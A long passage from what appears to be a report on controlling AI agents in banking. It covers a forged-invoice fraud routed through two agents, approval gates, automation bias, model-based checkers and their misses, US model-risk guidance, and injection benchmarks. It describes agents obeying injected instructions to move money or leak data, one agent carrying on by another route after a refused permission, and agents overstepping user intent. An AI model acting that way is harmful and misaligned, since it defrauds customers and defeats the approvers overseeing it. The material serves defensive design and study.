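Now a criminal sends a forged letter and invoice. The records agent accepts them and updates the supplier's account number. When the next payment to the old account fails, the repair agent looks up the approved details, finds the new number, and prepares a correction. An approver compares the correction with the supplier's record, sees that they match, and releases the money. The two agents have together redirected a payment without either exceeding its permissions.

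Segregation of duties works among people partly because a dishonest employee has to recruit a second one, who may refuse or report the attempt. Two agents that share a model offer less protection, because a forged letter that deceives one will probably deceive the other.

Software that looks for conflicting permissions usually checks one identity at a time, so it would treat the two agents here as unrelated. A better test is to check the transaction as a whole. The bank lists every person and agent behind the change to the payee, makes a second list for the payment, and blocks the payment if any name is on both. If one clerk had set both agents to work through delegated tokens, her name would be on both lists, because those tokens record the person as well as the agent. With standing permissions, the lists might contain only the two agents, and the bank would not block the payment.

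Even the better test fails if two different clerks were involved, because the two actions have only the forged letter in common. The bank can add the source document to each list to catch cases where both agents cite the same letter, but that would not have worked in the example above, because the repair agent never opened it. The bank would have stopped this fraud by phoning the supplier, on a number already on file, before the new details took effect. Delaying payments to recently changed accounts would also give the real supplier time to object.

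A bank cannot look for such pairs by hand. BNY's nearly 140 digital employees make more than 9,000 possible pairs, before counting groups of three or the agents that staff build for themselves. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* reports that, according to BNY executive Michael Demissie, every action is auditable and the bank logs the rationale. Such logs can help reconstruct a bad combination afterwards, but preventing one requires a check before the bank sends the payment.

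### Do narrow permissions defeat the purpose?

One objection to least privilege is that it requires somebody to anticipate what an agent will need, while a bank buys an agent to handle cases nobody anticipated. BNY's experience lends some support to this objection. The bank had tried automating payment repairs with software robots that followed a script through every screen, and Lewis said maintaining them was so much work that people were "effectively doing two jobs instead of one". An agent that stops at every unlisted action could bring back some of that work. Frustrated staff might then let it use their own logins, which would be worse than giving it slightly broader permissions than it needs.

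BNY's payment agent is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. The bank gave it one narrow task, and Microsoft says this was to make it trustworthy and auditable, not because the technology could do no more. At a hypothetical volume of 2,000 payments a day, saving five minutes on each would save about 167 hours of work daily, minus the time reviewers spend. This shows that an agent can be useful without the power to release money, though a broader agent might still have been better.

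A bank can also give an agent more freedom to investigate than to act. The scripted robots were troublesome because people had to specify how to do the work. An entitlement specifies only which operations are available, so the repair agent can still choose which record to open first or which explanation to pursue. Broader read access exposes the agent to more injected text and gives it more data to leak, but a bank can reduce these risks by limiting the agent to material linked to the case.

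In unusual cases, the agent can request an extra permission that covers one task and expires with the token. The bank can review the requests it refuses and, if the same harmless request keeps coming up, add that permission to the agent's standing ones. This works only if requests are rare. If half of all repairs need one, people will approve them by reflex, as the OpenID Foundation warns.

The objection is therefore fairly strong for reading and diagnosis, but weak for creating payees or releasing funds. Someone has to phone the supplier about new bank details anyway, so letting the agent activate them saves the bank very little. BNY appears to have expanded mostly by adding digital employees for specific jobs, rather than by giving one agent access across the bank. That keeps each set of permissions small but increases the number of pairs the bank has to check.

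## Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment: when a second person must approve

BNY's payment agent can't release money, so its safety depends on the person who reviews each corrected payment. Citibank had a stricter rule in August 2020, when three people had to approve a loan payment. All three approved one that mistakenly sent about $894 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon.

### What the three approvers saw

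Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, collecting the company's payments and passing them to the lenders. On 11 August, Revlon wanted to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest while a few of them swapped their shares of the loan for a new one. The Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, described what happened next in *In re Citibank* (2022).

The easiest way to make this payment in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to divert the principal to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank. Otherwise, Flexcube would send the principal to the lenders.

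The trial judge, Jesse Furman, found that the manual told staff to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. The maker, a contractor in India, filled in only PRINCIPAL. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reproduced the screen, which shows the principal directed to an internal ledger account. Nothing on it would look wrong to someone who didn't know the other two fields also had to be filled in.

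The checker, a manager on the contractor's team, didn't know either. The third person, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, received an email saying the principal was going to the wash account, and replied that it looked good. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't state the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the same warning would have appeared for a correct payment.

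Citi noticed the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others kept more than $500 million. New York law normally requires people to return money paid by mistake. One exception, called discharge for value, lets a creditor keep a mistaken repayment of a debt if the creditor had no notice of the mistake. Furman applied that exception in February 2021 and ruled for the lenders.

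The appeals court vacated the trial court's judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not due for another three years. Revlon was widely thought to be insolvent, and its debt was trading at 20% to 30% of face value. Citi's win took 25 months and depended partly on the loan not yet being due. In a 1991 case, New York's highest court had let a lender keep a bank's mistaken repayment of a loan that was already payable.

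### $81 trillion in the wrong field

In April 2024 Citi credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to the Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). A sanctions check had stopped four small payments to an account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they stayed stuck, so its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee didn't delete.

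A second employee checked the entry and missed the error too. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry posted, and Citi reversed the entry several hours later. No money left the bank. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, quotes Citi as saying that other controls would have stopped the funds from leaving. This claim is plausible for a sum more than 500 times the bank's market value, but less reassuring for a wrong amount that looks ordinary.

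Citi had ten such near misses of at least $1 billion that year and 13 the year before. The Washington Times (2025) reports another error, of about $6 billion, in which an employee pasted an account number into the amount field. The bank found the error the next business day.

The Revlon approvers all had the same wrong belief about the software, so the third signature added little. The employee who caught the $81 trillion error looked at different evidence, the account balances. A simple program could have made a similar check on the Revlon payment. Revlon had sent Citi only enough that afternoon to cover the interest, so a rule against paying out more than the borrower had paid in would have blocked the transfer, even though nobody understood the three fields.

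### How much does a second check help?

Suppose a maker gets 1% of payments wrong and an independent checker misses 5% of those errors. Then 1% × 5% = 0.05% of payments go out wrong, or 5 in every 10,000. This holds only if 5% is the checker's miss rate on this maker's errors. Someone who catches 95% of typing mistakes may still miss most errors that come from a belief they share with the maker. If the checker misses 60% of the maker's errors, 60 in every 10,000 payments go out wrong, twelve times as many.

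The overall miss rate could reach 60% if about 58% of the errors came from a shared misunderstanding. The checker would miss all of these and 5% of the rest, so if their share is *s*, the overall miss rate is *s* + 0.05(1 − *s*).

Telling the checker to be more careful barely helps. Even if they miss only 1% of the errors they don't share with the first person, the share of wrong payments falls only from 0.6% to about 0.58%. Adding approvers who share the misunderstanding can't push it below 0.58%, whereas two fully independent checkers would bring it down to 0.0025%. Giving the checker different evidence is much more effective. If that reduces shared errors from 58% to 10% of all errors, only 0.145% of payments go out wrong.

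### A working gate for an agent's payments

When the maker is an AI agent, the approver is in much the same position as the manager in Delaware, who had a message describing what the payment would do. The agent's message can be wrong even without an attack, because the model that writes the summary may have misread the manual.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, measured how much the source of that message matters. They had 15 language models approve or refuse agents' requests. The models caught 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's own description, and 98% when they read a card that separate software had built from the actual tool call. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a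 bank's staff would catch a bad request.

The bank should therefore generate the approval screen with software the agent can't alter. The screen should show the payee, the account number, the amount and the effect on the bank's balances. The payment system can find that effect by calculating the ledger entries without posting them. For Revlon, the screen might have shown $902 million leaving the bank and $7.8 million received from Revlon. The bank can put the agent's explanation underneath, labelled as unverified, or leave it out.

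The approval must also apply to one exact transaction, which could work as follows.

1. The agent submits the payment, and the gate stores a copy that the agent cannot edit.
2. The gate computes a digest of the copy, a short code that changes if any detail of the payment changes.
3. The approver reads the screen and signs the digest on their own device, which the agent cannot reach.
4. The gate releases the stored payment once, before a deadline. If anyone has changed the payee, amount or date, the digest no longer matches and the approval is void.

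European payment rules already require something similar when customers approve remote payments. The approval code must be tied to the payee and the amount, and changing either invalidates the code. Software for building agents often doesn't meet this standard. Kodathala and colleagues were able to measure the link between approval and action in eight agent frameworks. In four of them, the action could change after approval.

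The gate also needs cumulative limits to catch split payments. Suppose payments of £50,000 or more need approval and an agent sends £240,000 as five payments of £48,000. If the gate adds up everything sent to the same account in the past 24 hours, the second payment brings the total to £96,000 and needs approval. The total should include payments from every agent and clerk, and a separate weekly limit should catch an agent that sends £48,000 a day.

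Some requests look harmless unless the approver knows what happened earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows an injected instruction to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the file contains data the user told the agent not to send. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the approver the user's original instruction word for word, beside a statement of what the action would do given the earlier steps, with links to the evidence.

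When an approver refuses a payment, the bank should also freeze the whole case, so that the agent can't try again with a different payee record or a smaller amount. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

### How often do people catch a bad request?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough. Three experiments from 2026 measured how well people resist it when an agent asks for permission.

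The largest study comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces these prompts, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Those limitations don't explain the lower rate later in sessions as well as they explain the low overall rate, although people who got through more prompts may also have been hastier.

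Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four approval screens but did not randomise anything related to fatigue. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

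| Experiment | What the approver had | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The exact tool call | 57% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The instruction and a full log | 68% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 76% |
| Yan | A prompt for every action | 60% |
| Yan | Prompts only for actions a model had flagged | 54% |
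| Yan | Standing rules the user had written | 40% |
| Anthropic | An ordinary prompt, with one dangerous command per session | 14% |

Most of the improvement in Hossain and colleagues' experiment came from giving people more information. The last improvement, from the full log to the consequence view, was an estimated 7.9 percentage points and might be chance, since its 95% interval includes zero. With more information, people also took longer to decide (a median of 33 seconds with the consequence view, compared with 16 with the short description) and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

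The three experiments used different tasks, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But half the requests were bad in the first, seven in 18 in the second, and only one per session in Anthropic's, where people caught the fewest. Payment errors are also rare, so a bank probably shouldn't expect its reviewers to do as well as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers. If an agent got 1% of payments wrong and a reviewer caught only 14% of those errors, 0.86% of payments would still be wrong.

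Records of real use also suggest that people approve requests without checking them carefully. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of the requested actions are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they seem to pay attention when asked about the task as a whole. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may come from fatigue and deadlines rather than growing trust.

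*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do; some cases involved both. None of this evidence comes from bank staff approving payments. Bank staff have training, and their jobs may depend on approving payments correctly, but the people who approved the Revlon transfer made their mistake under the same pressure.

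### Can a second model be the checker?

Unlike a human reviewer, a model doesn't get tired. In the experiment with testers, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't fall in longer sessions. But at a bank, a model that checks payments might miss the same errors as the agent that makes them.

Anthropic tries to limit this by restricting what the checking model reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the checking model's decision, and text hidden in a document doesn't reach that model directly.

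An earlier version of this check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An agent that oversteps has often made the same misjudgement, so the agent and the checker may well share this error.

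If the checker also missed 17% of wrong payments, a 1% error rate would fall to 0.17%, which would be much better than a tired reviewer would achieve. But a checker that can't read tool results can't tell whether an account number came from the supplier's record or from a forged email. Like the repair tool, the checker should look up the payee in the bank's own records, without using anything the first agent retrieved.

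Using a checker model from another developer may help, but two models can still share training data and read the same misleading manual. A bank should measure how often the checker misses the payment agent's errors instead of assuming that the two fail independently. It can collect errors the agent has actually made, mix them with correct payments, and count how many the checker misses. The bank needs to block test payments at a later step so that a wrong approval never sends money. The same test works for human reviewers and gives the bank the miss rate it needs for the arithmetic. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure, and large payments deserve at least as much caution.

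### Every action, or only the exceptions?

Most current agents finish the whole task before the user inspects the result, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). This works for a draft report, but it is too late to stop a payment that has already been sent. A bank therefore has to choose between approving every action beforehand and approving only the exceptions.

The best evidence for requiring approval for every action is Yan's experiment, in which people who saw all 18 actions stopped the most overreach. Participants who wrote standing rules received fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% among those who saw everything. Most of their rules required the agent to ask first, so they had put off the decision and then said yes.

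But an 18-action session is too short to show what happens after hours of approvals. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 2,000 payments a day would take more than 18 hours. If only 5% needed review, the work would take 55 minutes and leave time to phone a supplier. Anthropic's figures suggest that someone who reviews all 2,000 will be missing a lot by the afternoon.

Under approval by exception, nobody reviews a bad payment if the software classes it as routine. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which some rules always block an action, others always allow it, and a person reviews the rest. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether the bank can undo it. The Revlon payment was labelled as a routine interest payment plus an internal transfer, so rules that relied on the label would have let it through. Yan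 also tested a model that sorts tools into categories such as spending or deleting, and it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a user's rule should have blocked.

For payments, approval by exception is the better choice if the rules use facts the payment system can verify, such as the account number, the cumulative total and whether the money leaves the bank. A person should still approve every payment to a new or recently changed account, every large payment the bank can't recall, and everything a new agent does until the bank has measured its error rate. Staff should also review a random sample of the payments that went through automatically, because otherwise the bank would learn about errors in its rules only from customers or from its losses.

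## The US model risk guidance of April 2026: rules that leave agents out

When a bank reviews everything a new agent does until it knows the agent's error rate, it is doing a form of model validation, the testing banks already apply to credit scores and pricing formulas. US regulators described how to do this testing in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they replaced that guidance with SR 26-2, which excludes AI agents. Banks must still control their agents, but the regulators have not told them what evidence would show that an agent is fit to use.

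### Two definitions of a model

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, which insures deposits) issued the new guidance together. The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative, such as an expert's judgement, but the output had to be a quantity.

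The 2026 definition, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps most of this wording but covers only "complex" methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and rule-based software that isn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A credit score meets both the old and new definitions, but a conventional script that picks a repair from a payment's rejection code does not meet the new one.

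The guidance mentions agents only in its third footnote, which excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote leaves the controls for anything outside the guidance to each bank's own "risk management and governance practices". A bank therefore has to choose controls for its agents and be ready to defend them, but the agencies don't say whether those controls should include validation, an inventory or anything else. Traditional models and other kinds of AI remain covered, so if a payment-repair agent consults a fraud score, the guidance applies to the model behind the score but not to the agent.

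The guidance is mild even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say that failing to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism. They can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The website State of AI quotes a passage from the 2021 handbook saying that the controls on an AI system should match the risk of the function it supports, even if the system doesn't count as a model. That instruction was more useful for agents than the footnote, because it gave banks and examiners a standard for judging the controls.

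### What has followed since April

In April the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The request does not seem to have appeared by early December, and Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, published on 3 December, treats the exclusion of agents from the guidance as still current.

The OCC has gone further than the other two agencies. On 4 November it published *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title is the federal government's new term for AI under an executive order. The OCC wrote the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already covers the rest. Its main principle is that controls could be stricter where an agent's failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. In the OCC's example, a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions could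 be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

The framework gives little firm guidance on validation. Some model risk principles "may be instructive" for agents, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how harmful, changeable and unpredictable the system is. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Still, a bank would be unwise to ignore it, because it lists topics that examiners may raise.

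*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number.

### Is a payment-repair agent a model?

The footnote excludes agents from SR 26-2, but a bank still has to decide which staff will check them. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes how banks spent heavily on validation cycles, documentation and model risk departments under the 2011 guidance. Those departments have the most relevant skills for checking agents, but internal rules may still limit them to reviewing what counts as a model.

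The language model inside the repair agent comes closest to meeting the definition. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, which is a quantitative estimate based on statistics. But the bank uses only the resulting tool call, such as a request to correct payment 4471, and a request is not an estimate. A lawyer could argue either side, and the agencies call these systems "models" in the sentence that excludes them.

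The rest of the agent fits the 2026 definition of a model less well. Its instructions are a page of English. Its permissions are fixed rules and most of its tools are ordinary software, both of which the definition excludes. The fraud score is an exception, since it is a model by any definition. The payment records and emails the agent retrieves are input data, and so is its memory, which consists of notes from earlier steps or cases.

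Yet a change to any of these parts can change what the agent does. If somebody adds "clear the queue by 5 pm" to the instructions, the agent may start skipping its check of the supplier's file. If its memory holds a note that a certain supplier often changes banks, it may treat the next change of bank as normal. A validator who tested only the parts that count as models would miss both problems.

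### One model, several models or a system?

A bank could treat the whole agent as one model, treat only the models inside it as models, or treat it as a system that contains models. The choice determines what the bank records and when it retests.

| | One model | Several models | A system containing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | One entry for the agent | Separate entries for the language model and the fraud score | An entry for the agent, linked to entries for its parts |
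| Validation | The whole agent, as a unit | Each model alone | Each model alone, then the agent doing its job |
| Change control | Any change reopens the whole validation | Only a change to a model counts | Each change triggers tests of whatever it could affect |
| Monitoring | Whether repairs succeed | Each model's accuracy | Both, plus which tools the agent calls |

The approaches differ in how they handle a vendor's update to the language model. Suppose a bank has 140 agents that all use the same model, and the vendor updates it monthly. Under the one-model approach, the bank would face 140 × 12 = 1,680 full validations a year. Nobody would do them all properly, so staff would be tempted to label most updates as minor. Under the several-models approach, the bank validates each update once for all 140 agents, but may never check how each agent behaves with the new version. Under the system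 approach, the bank validates each update once, and software then reruns each agent's own tests.

In the second, the bank gives the repair agent a tool for searching email. The agent can now read a criminal's message, but the several-models approach requires no review because no model has changed. The other two approaches require a review.

The system approach is the best of the three, although it needs more record-keeping and someone to keep the links up to date. It also creates a risk that the model validators check the language model, the technology department checks the tools, and nobody checks the agent. The bank can prevent this by making one person responsible for the whole entry. In SR 26-2, the agencies already ask banks to consider the combined risk from models that interact or rely on the same data and assumptions.

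The agencies advise extra analysis when a bank uses a model beyond its original purpose. If the bank built the fraud score to help human analysts and now feeds it to an agent, that is a new use, and the bank should check whether the agent handles borderline scores as an analyst would.

### What can validation establish?

Under SR 26-2, validators examine a model's conceptual soundness (whether its design and assumptions make sense) and do outcomes analysis, which compares its outputs with what happened. The agencies also call for effective challenge, in which independent experts criticise the model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. All three are harder when the system chooses its own sequence of actions.

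A validator can ask why a credit model's formula includes income and whether the effect of income is plausible. The repair agent has no formula to examine, and the vendor may not reveal how it built the language model. The agencies already accept that vendors withhold code and data, and that comparing a model with others may be more practical than reviewing its theory. Even a validator who knew the whole design could not predict which steps the agent would take. An agent with eight tools can make six calls in 8⁶ = 262,144 different sequences, and varying the payments and account numbers in each call adds more.

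Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* proposes that validators review the parts the bank designed, which are the instructions, the tool permissions and the rules for passing a case to a person. Roval sells software for governing agents, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The proposal is still a good one, because a test of the payment tool's £25,000 limit, for example, holds for every sequence of actions the agent might choose.

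Outcomes analysis has a different weakness, because a good result can come from a bad process. The agent might repair two payments that both reach the right supplier, after checking one account number against the approved record and copying the other from an email that happened to be genuine. Outcomes analysis would count both as successes, so the validator also has to score the steps the agent took.

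A bank also needs many tests to show that serious errors are rare. If an agent makes no serious error in *n* independent tests, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 500 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 12 bad repairs a day at a bank that makes 2,000 repairs a day. To be equally confident of an error rate below one in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 clean tests, and the test cases would have to resemble real work. Changing to a new version of the language model weakens this evidence, because the bank tested the previous version.

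Effective challenge depends partly on repeatable results. A validator who questions a credit score can run the model again on the same data and get the same number. An agent may take different steps the second time, so the team that built it can dismiss a bad run as a fluke. The validator needs a full record of the original run and should repeat the case many times to estimate how often the problem occurs. Validators also need the power to stop an agent from being used. Roval calls a function "a paper trail" if it can raise concerns but not stop a deployment.

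Banks have let fraud models block card payments automatically for years, so Roval goes too far when it argues that SR 26-2 assumes a person will decide what to do with a model's output. But a fraud model chooses between a few outcomes that the bank fixed in advance, and the bank can work out the cost of each. With an agent, validators also have to ask whether it had authority for each step and whether the bank could reverse that step.

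An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), concludes that it is "nearly impossible" to validate tools like these before deployment. This is fair if it means complete validation, since vendors keep changing the tools and staff keep finding new uses for them. But a bank doesn't need to know everything an agent might do if it has restricted what the agent can do. When a bank urgently needs a model before validation is finished, the agencies suggest in SR 26-2 that it limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. An agent is always in a similar position, so a bank should start it with narrow permissions and widen them only as evidence accumulates.

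### A sample inventory entry

The OCC's framework lists what a bank may document before it deploys an agent. As Morrison Foerster summarises it, the list covers what the agent is and isn't for, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may use, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The entry below applies that list to the payment-repair agent, using invented details.

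| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and owner | Payment-repair agent, version 3.2; the head of payment repairs, by name |
| Purpose | Find out why payments failed and draft corrections |
| Not for | Creating payees, clearing sanctions alerts, releasing money |
| Who may start it | Clerks in payment repairs; no other agent |
| Language model | Vendor, model name and exact version |
| Linked models | Fraud score, validated separately under SR 26-2 |
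| Instructions and tools | Instructions, version 18; five tools, of which one writes drafts |
| Data and memory | Payments in its queue, approved payee records, linked emails; memory wiped after each case |
| Limits | £25,000 a payment, 50 corrections an hour, £500,000 a day |
| Approval | A person who did not start the task |
| Risk rating | High, because the bank may be unable to recall a released payment |
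| Test evidence | 3,000 test repairs with no wrong payee, so probably an error rate below 0.1% |
| Test again after | Any change to the model, instructions, tools, data sources or limits |
| Monitor | Refusals by approvers, returned payments, skipped payee checks |
| Suspend if | Any draft names an account outside the approved records |
| If suspended | Cases go to the manual repair team |

The exact version of the language model is easy to get wrong because some vendors offer a general name that always points to their newest release. A bank that records only this name can't tell when the model changed. It should ask the vendor for a fixed version and its withdrawal date, so it has time to test the next one.

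The bank should read the approvers' refusal rate alongside their results on planted errors. The entry should also link to any other agent that works on the same payments, so that reviewers can check the agents' permissions together.

### The same agent in the UK, Canada and Singapore

Other countries' rules bring the repair agent in more readily, largely because they define the output of a model more broadly.

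In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model allows qualitative output, so a drafted correction can count as model output. The language model, and probably the agent, would belong in the bank's model inventory and need independent validation. The regulator also asks banks to consider applying model controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, which SR 26-2 excludes. A US bank with a British subsidiary might therefore have to include an agent in its UK model inventory even though the US guidance doesn't cover it.

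Canada's banking regulator published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning and requires only that a model process inputs to generate results. The repair agent easily fits that definition. The definition doesn't specify whether the agent is one model or several, so Canadian banks have until May 2027 to decide how to list it.

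Singapore's approach comes closest to treating an agent as a system. It depends least on the word "model", so it avoids most of the argument about definitions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that cover AI agents by name. Under the proposal, a bank would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its potential impact, complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. The repair agent would be included whether or not it produces a quantitative estimate.

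None of the three specifies how many tests are enough or how a bank should validate a sequence of actions. They improve on the US position by requiring a bank to put the agent on a list and have someone examine it.

### Sensible restraint or a gap?

The case for excluding agents from the US guidance starts with how banks and examiners used the old version. Orrick notes that, according to the industry and the OCC, they were applying it more prescriptively than the agencies had intended, especially at community banks. If the guidance had covered agents, banks could have written long validation files on the language model and given little attention to permissions, which matter more. The American Banker article on regulatory silence adds that a bank takes a risk by not using AI. If its validation process keeps out a tool that finds security flaws, criminals with similar tools will have an advantage.

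The exclusion also leaves a bank's other duties in place. Laws on payments, lending and privacy apply to an agent's actions, as do the general requirements to run a bank safely and to manage vendors. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use. By June, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

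Critics accept much of this but object that the agencies removed one framework without replacing it. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, points out that SR 11-7 gave every model an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. Agents now have none of these by default, even though they pass work to one another and can spread an error through a whole process. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

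The agencies were right to keep agents out of SR 26-2, because a definition built around estimates would have drawn attention to the wrong part of the system. But the general duty to be safe and sound is a weak substitute for a standard, because it is easiest to apply after something goes wrong. Two banks could run the same repair agent, one with 30,000 tests and the other with a vendor demonstration, and neither would depart from the guidance. The OCC's framework helps examiners notice the difference, but it sets no minimum and doesn't bind the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

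A separate change widens the gap. The OCC and the FDIC have adopted standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop such limits because of AI risks. An incomplete list of agents, or a missing test after a vendor's update, looks like a documentation problem until money goes to the wrong account, so an examiner who finds one may struggle to make the bank fix it in time. A short rule requiring banks to list every agent that can change something, name its owner and retest it after each change would give examiners firmer grounds to demand a fix. The agencies could write this rule without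 first deciding whether an agent is a model.

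## Simulated bank tests: how reliably agents act and resist manipulation

A bank can't retest an agent on real accounts after each change, because the changed agent is unproven. Researchers have built simulated banks for this purpose, with invented customers, working tools and a database that records what the agent did. In these simulations, they measure whether the agent completes the task, whether it obeys the bank's policy while doing so, and whether it resists people who try to manipulate it. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

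### AgentDojo's bank in 2024

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early example, tests agents on banking, email, travel and workplace chat. The banking part has 11 tools, 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and nine attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal gives 144 attack tests. In each one, the researchers place the attacker's instruction in material the agent will read, and a program then checks the records to see whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted.

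Debenedetti and colleagues measured how often agents completed tasks without an attack, how often they completed them correctly during one, and how often attacks reached their goal. Without an attack, the 2024 models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks across all four settings. Attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best agents. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection worked. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that an agent is incompetent, so a bank should consider it alongside the completion rate.

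### How many tasks do agents complete?

The τ-bench family of tests began in 2024 with 165 tasks in retail and airline customer service, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. A language model plays the customer, and the agent passes if the database ends up in the correct state. In March 2026, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated bank called τ-Banking. Its 97 tasks, which include disputing transactions and replacing lost cards, need an average of 9.5 tool calls each. The agent starts with 14 tools and has to find others by searching 698 documents of policies and product terms.

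The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. When agents received exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so finding the right policy was only part of the difficulty. In one task, a customer claimed that the bank had approved all of their disputes and asked for the money. Many agents paid without checking, although the bank's system had just shown that a dispute was still under review.

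Scores have doubled since then. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Artificial Analysis ran these tests itself, so some of the gain may come from a different set-up.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on commercial banking work, such as settling loans and reconciling returned payments. Half of the 50 tasks are single assignments. In the other half, a simulated manager supplies information, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions. Each model attempted each task eight times, and an attempt passed only if it met every scored requirement.

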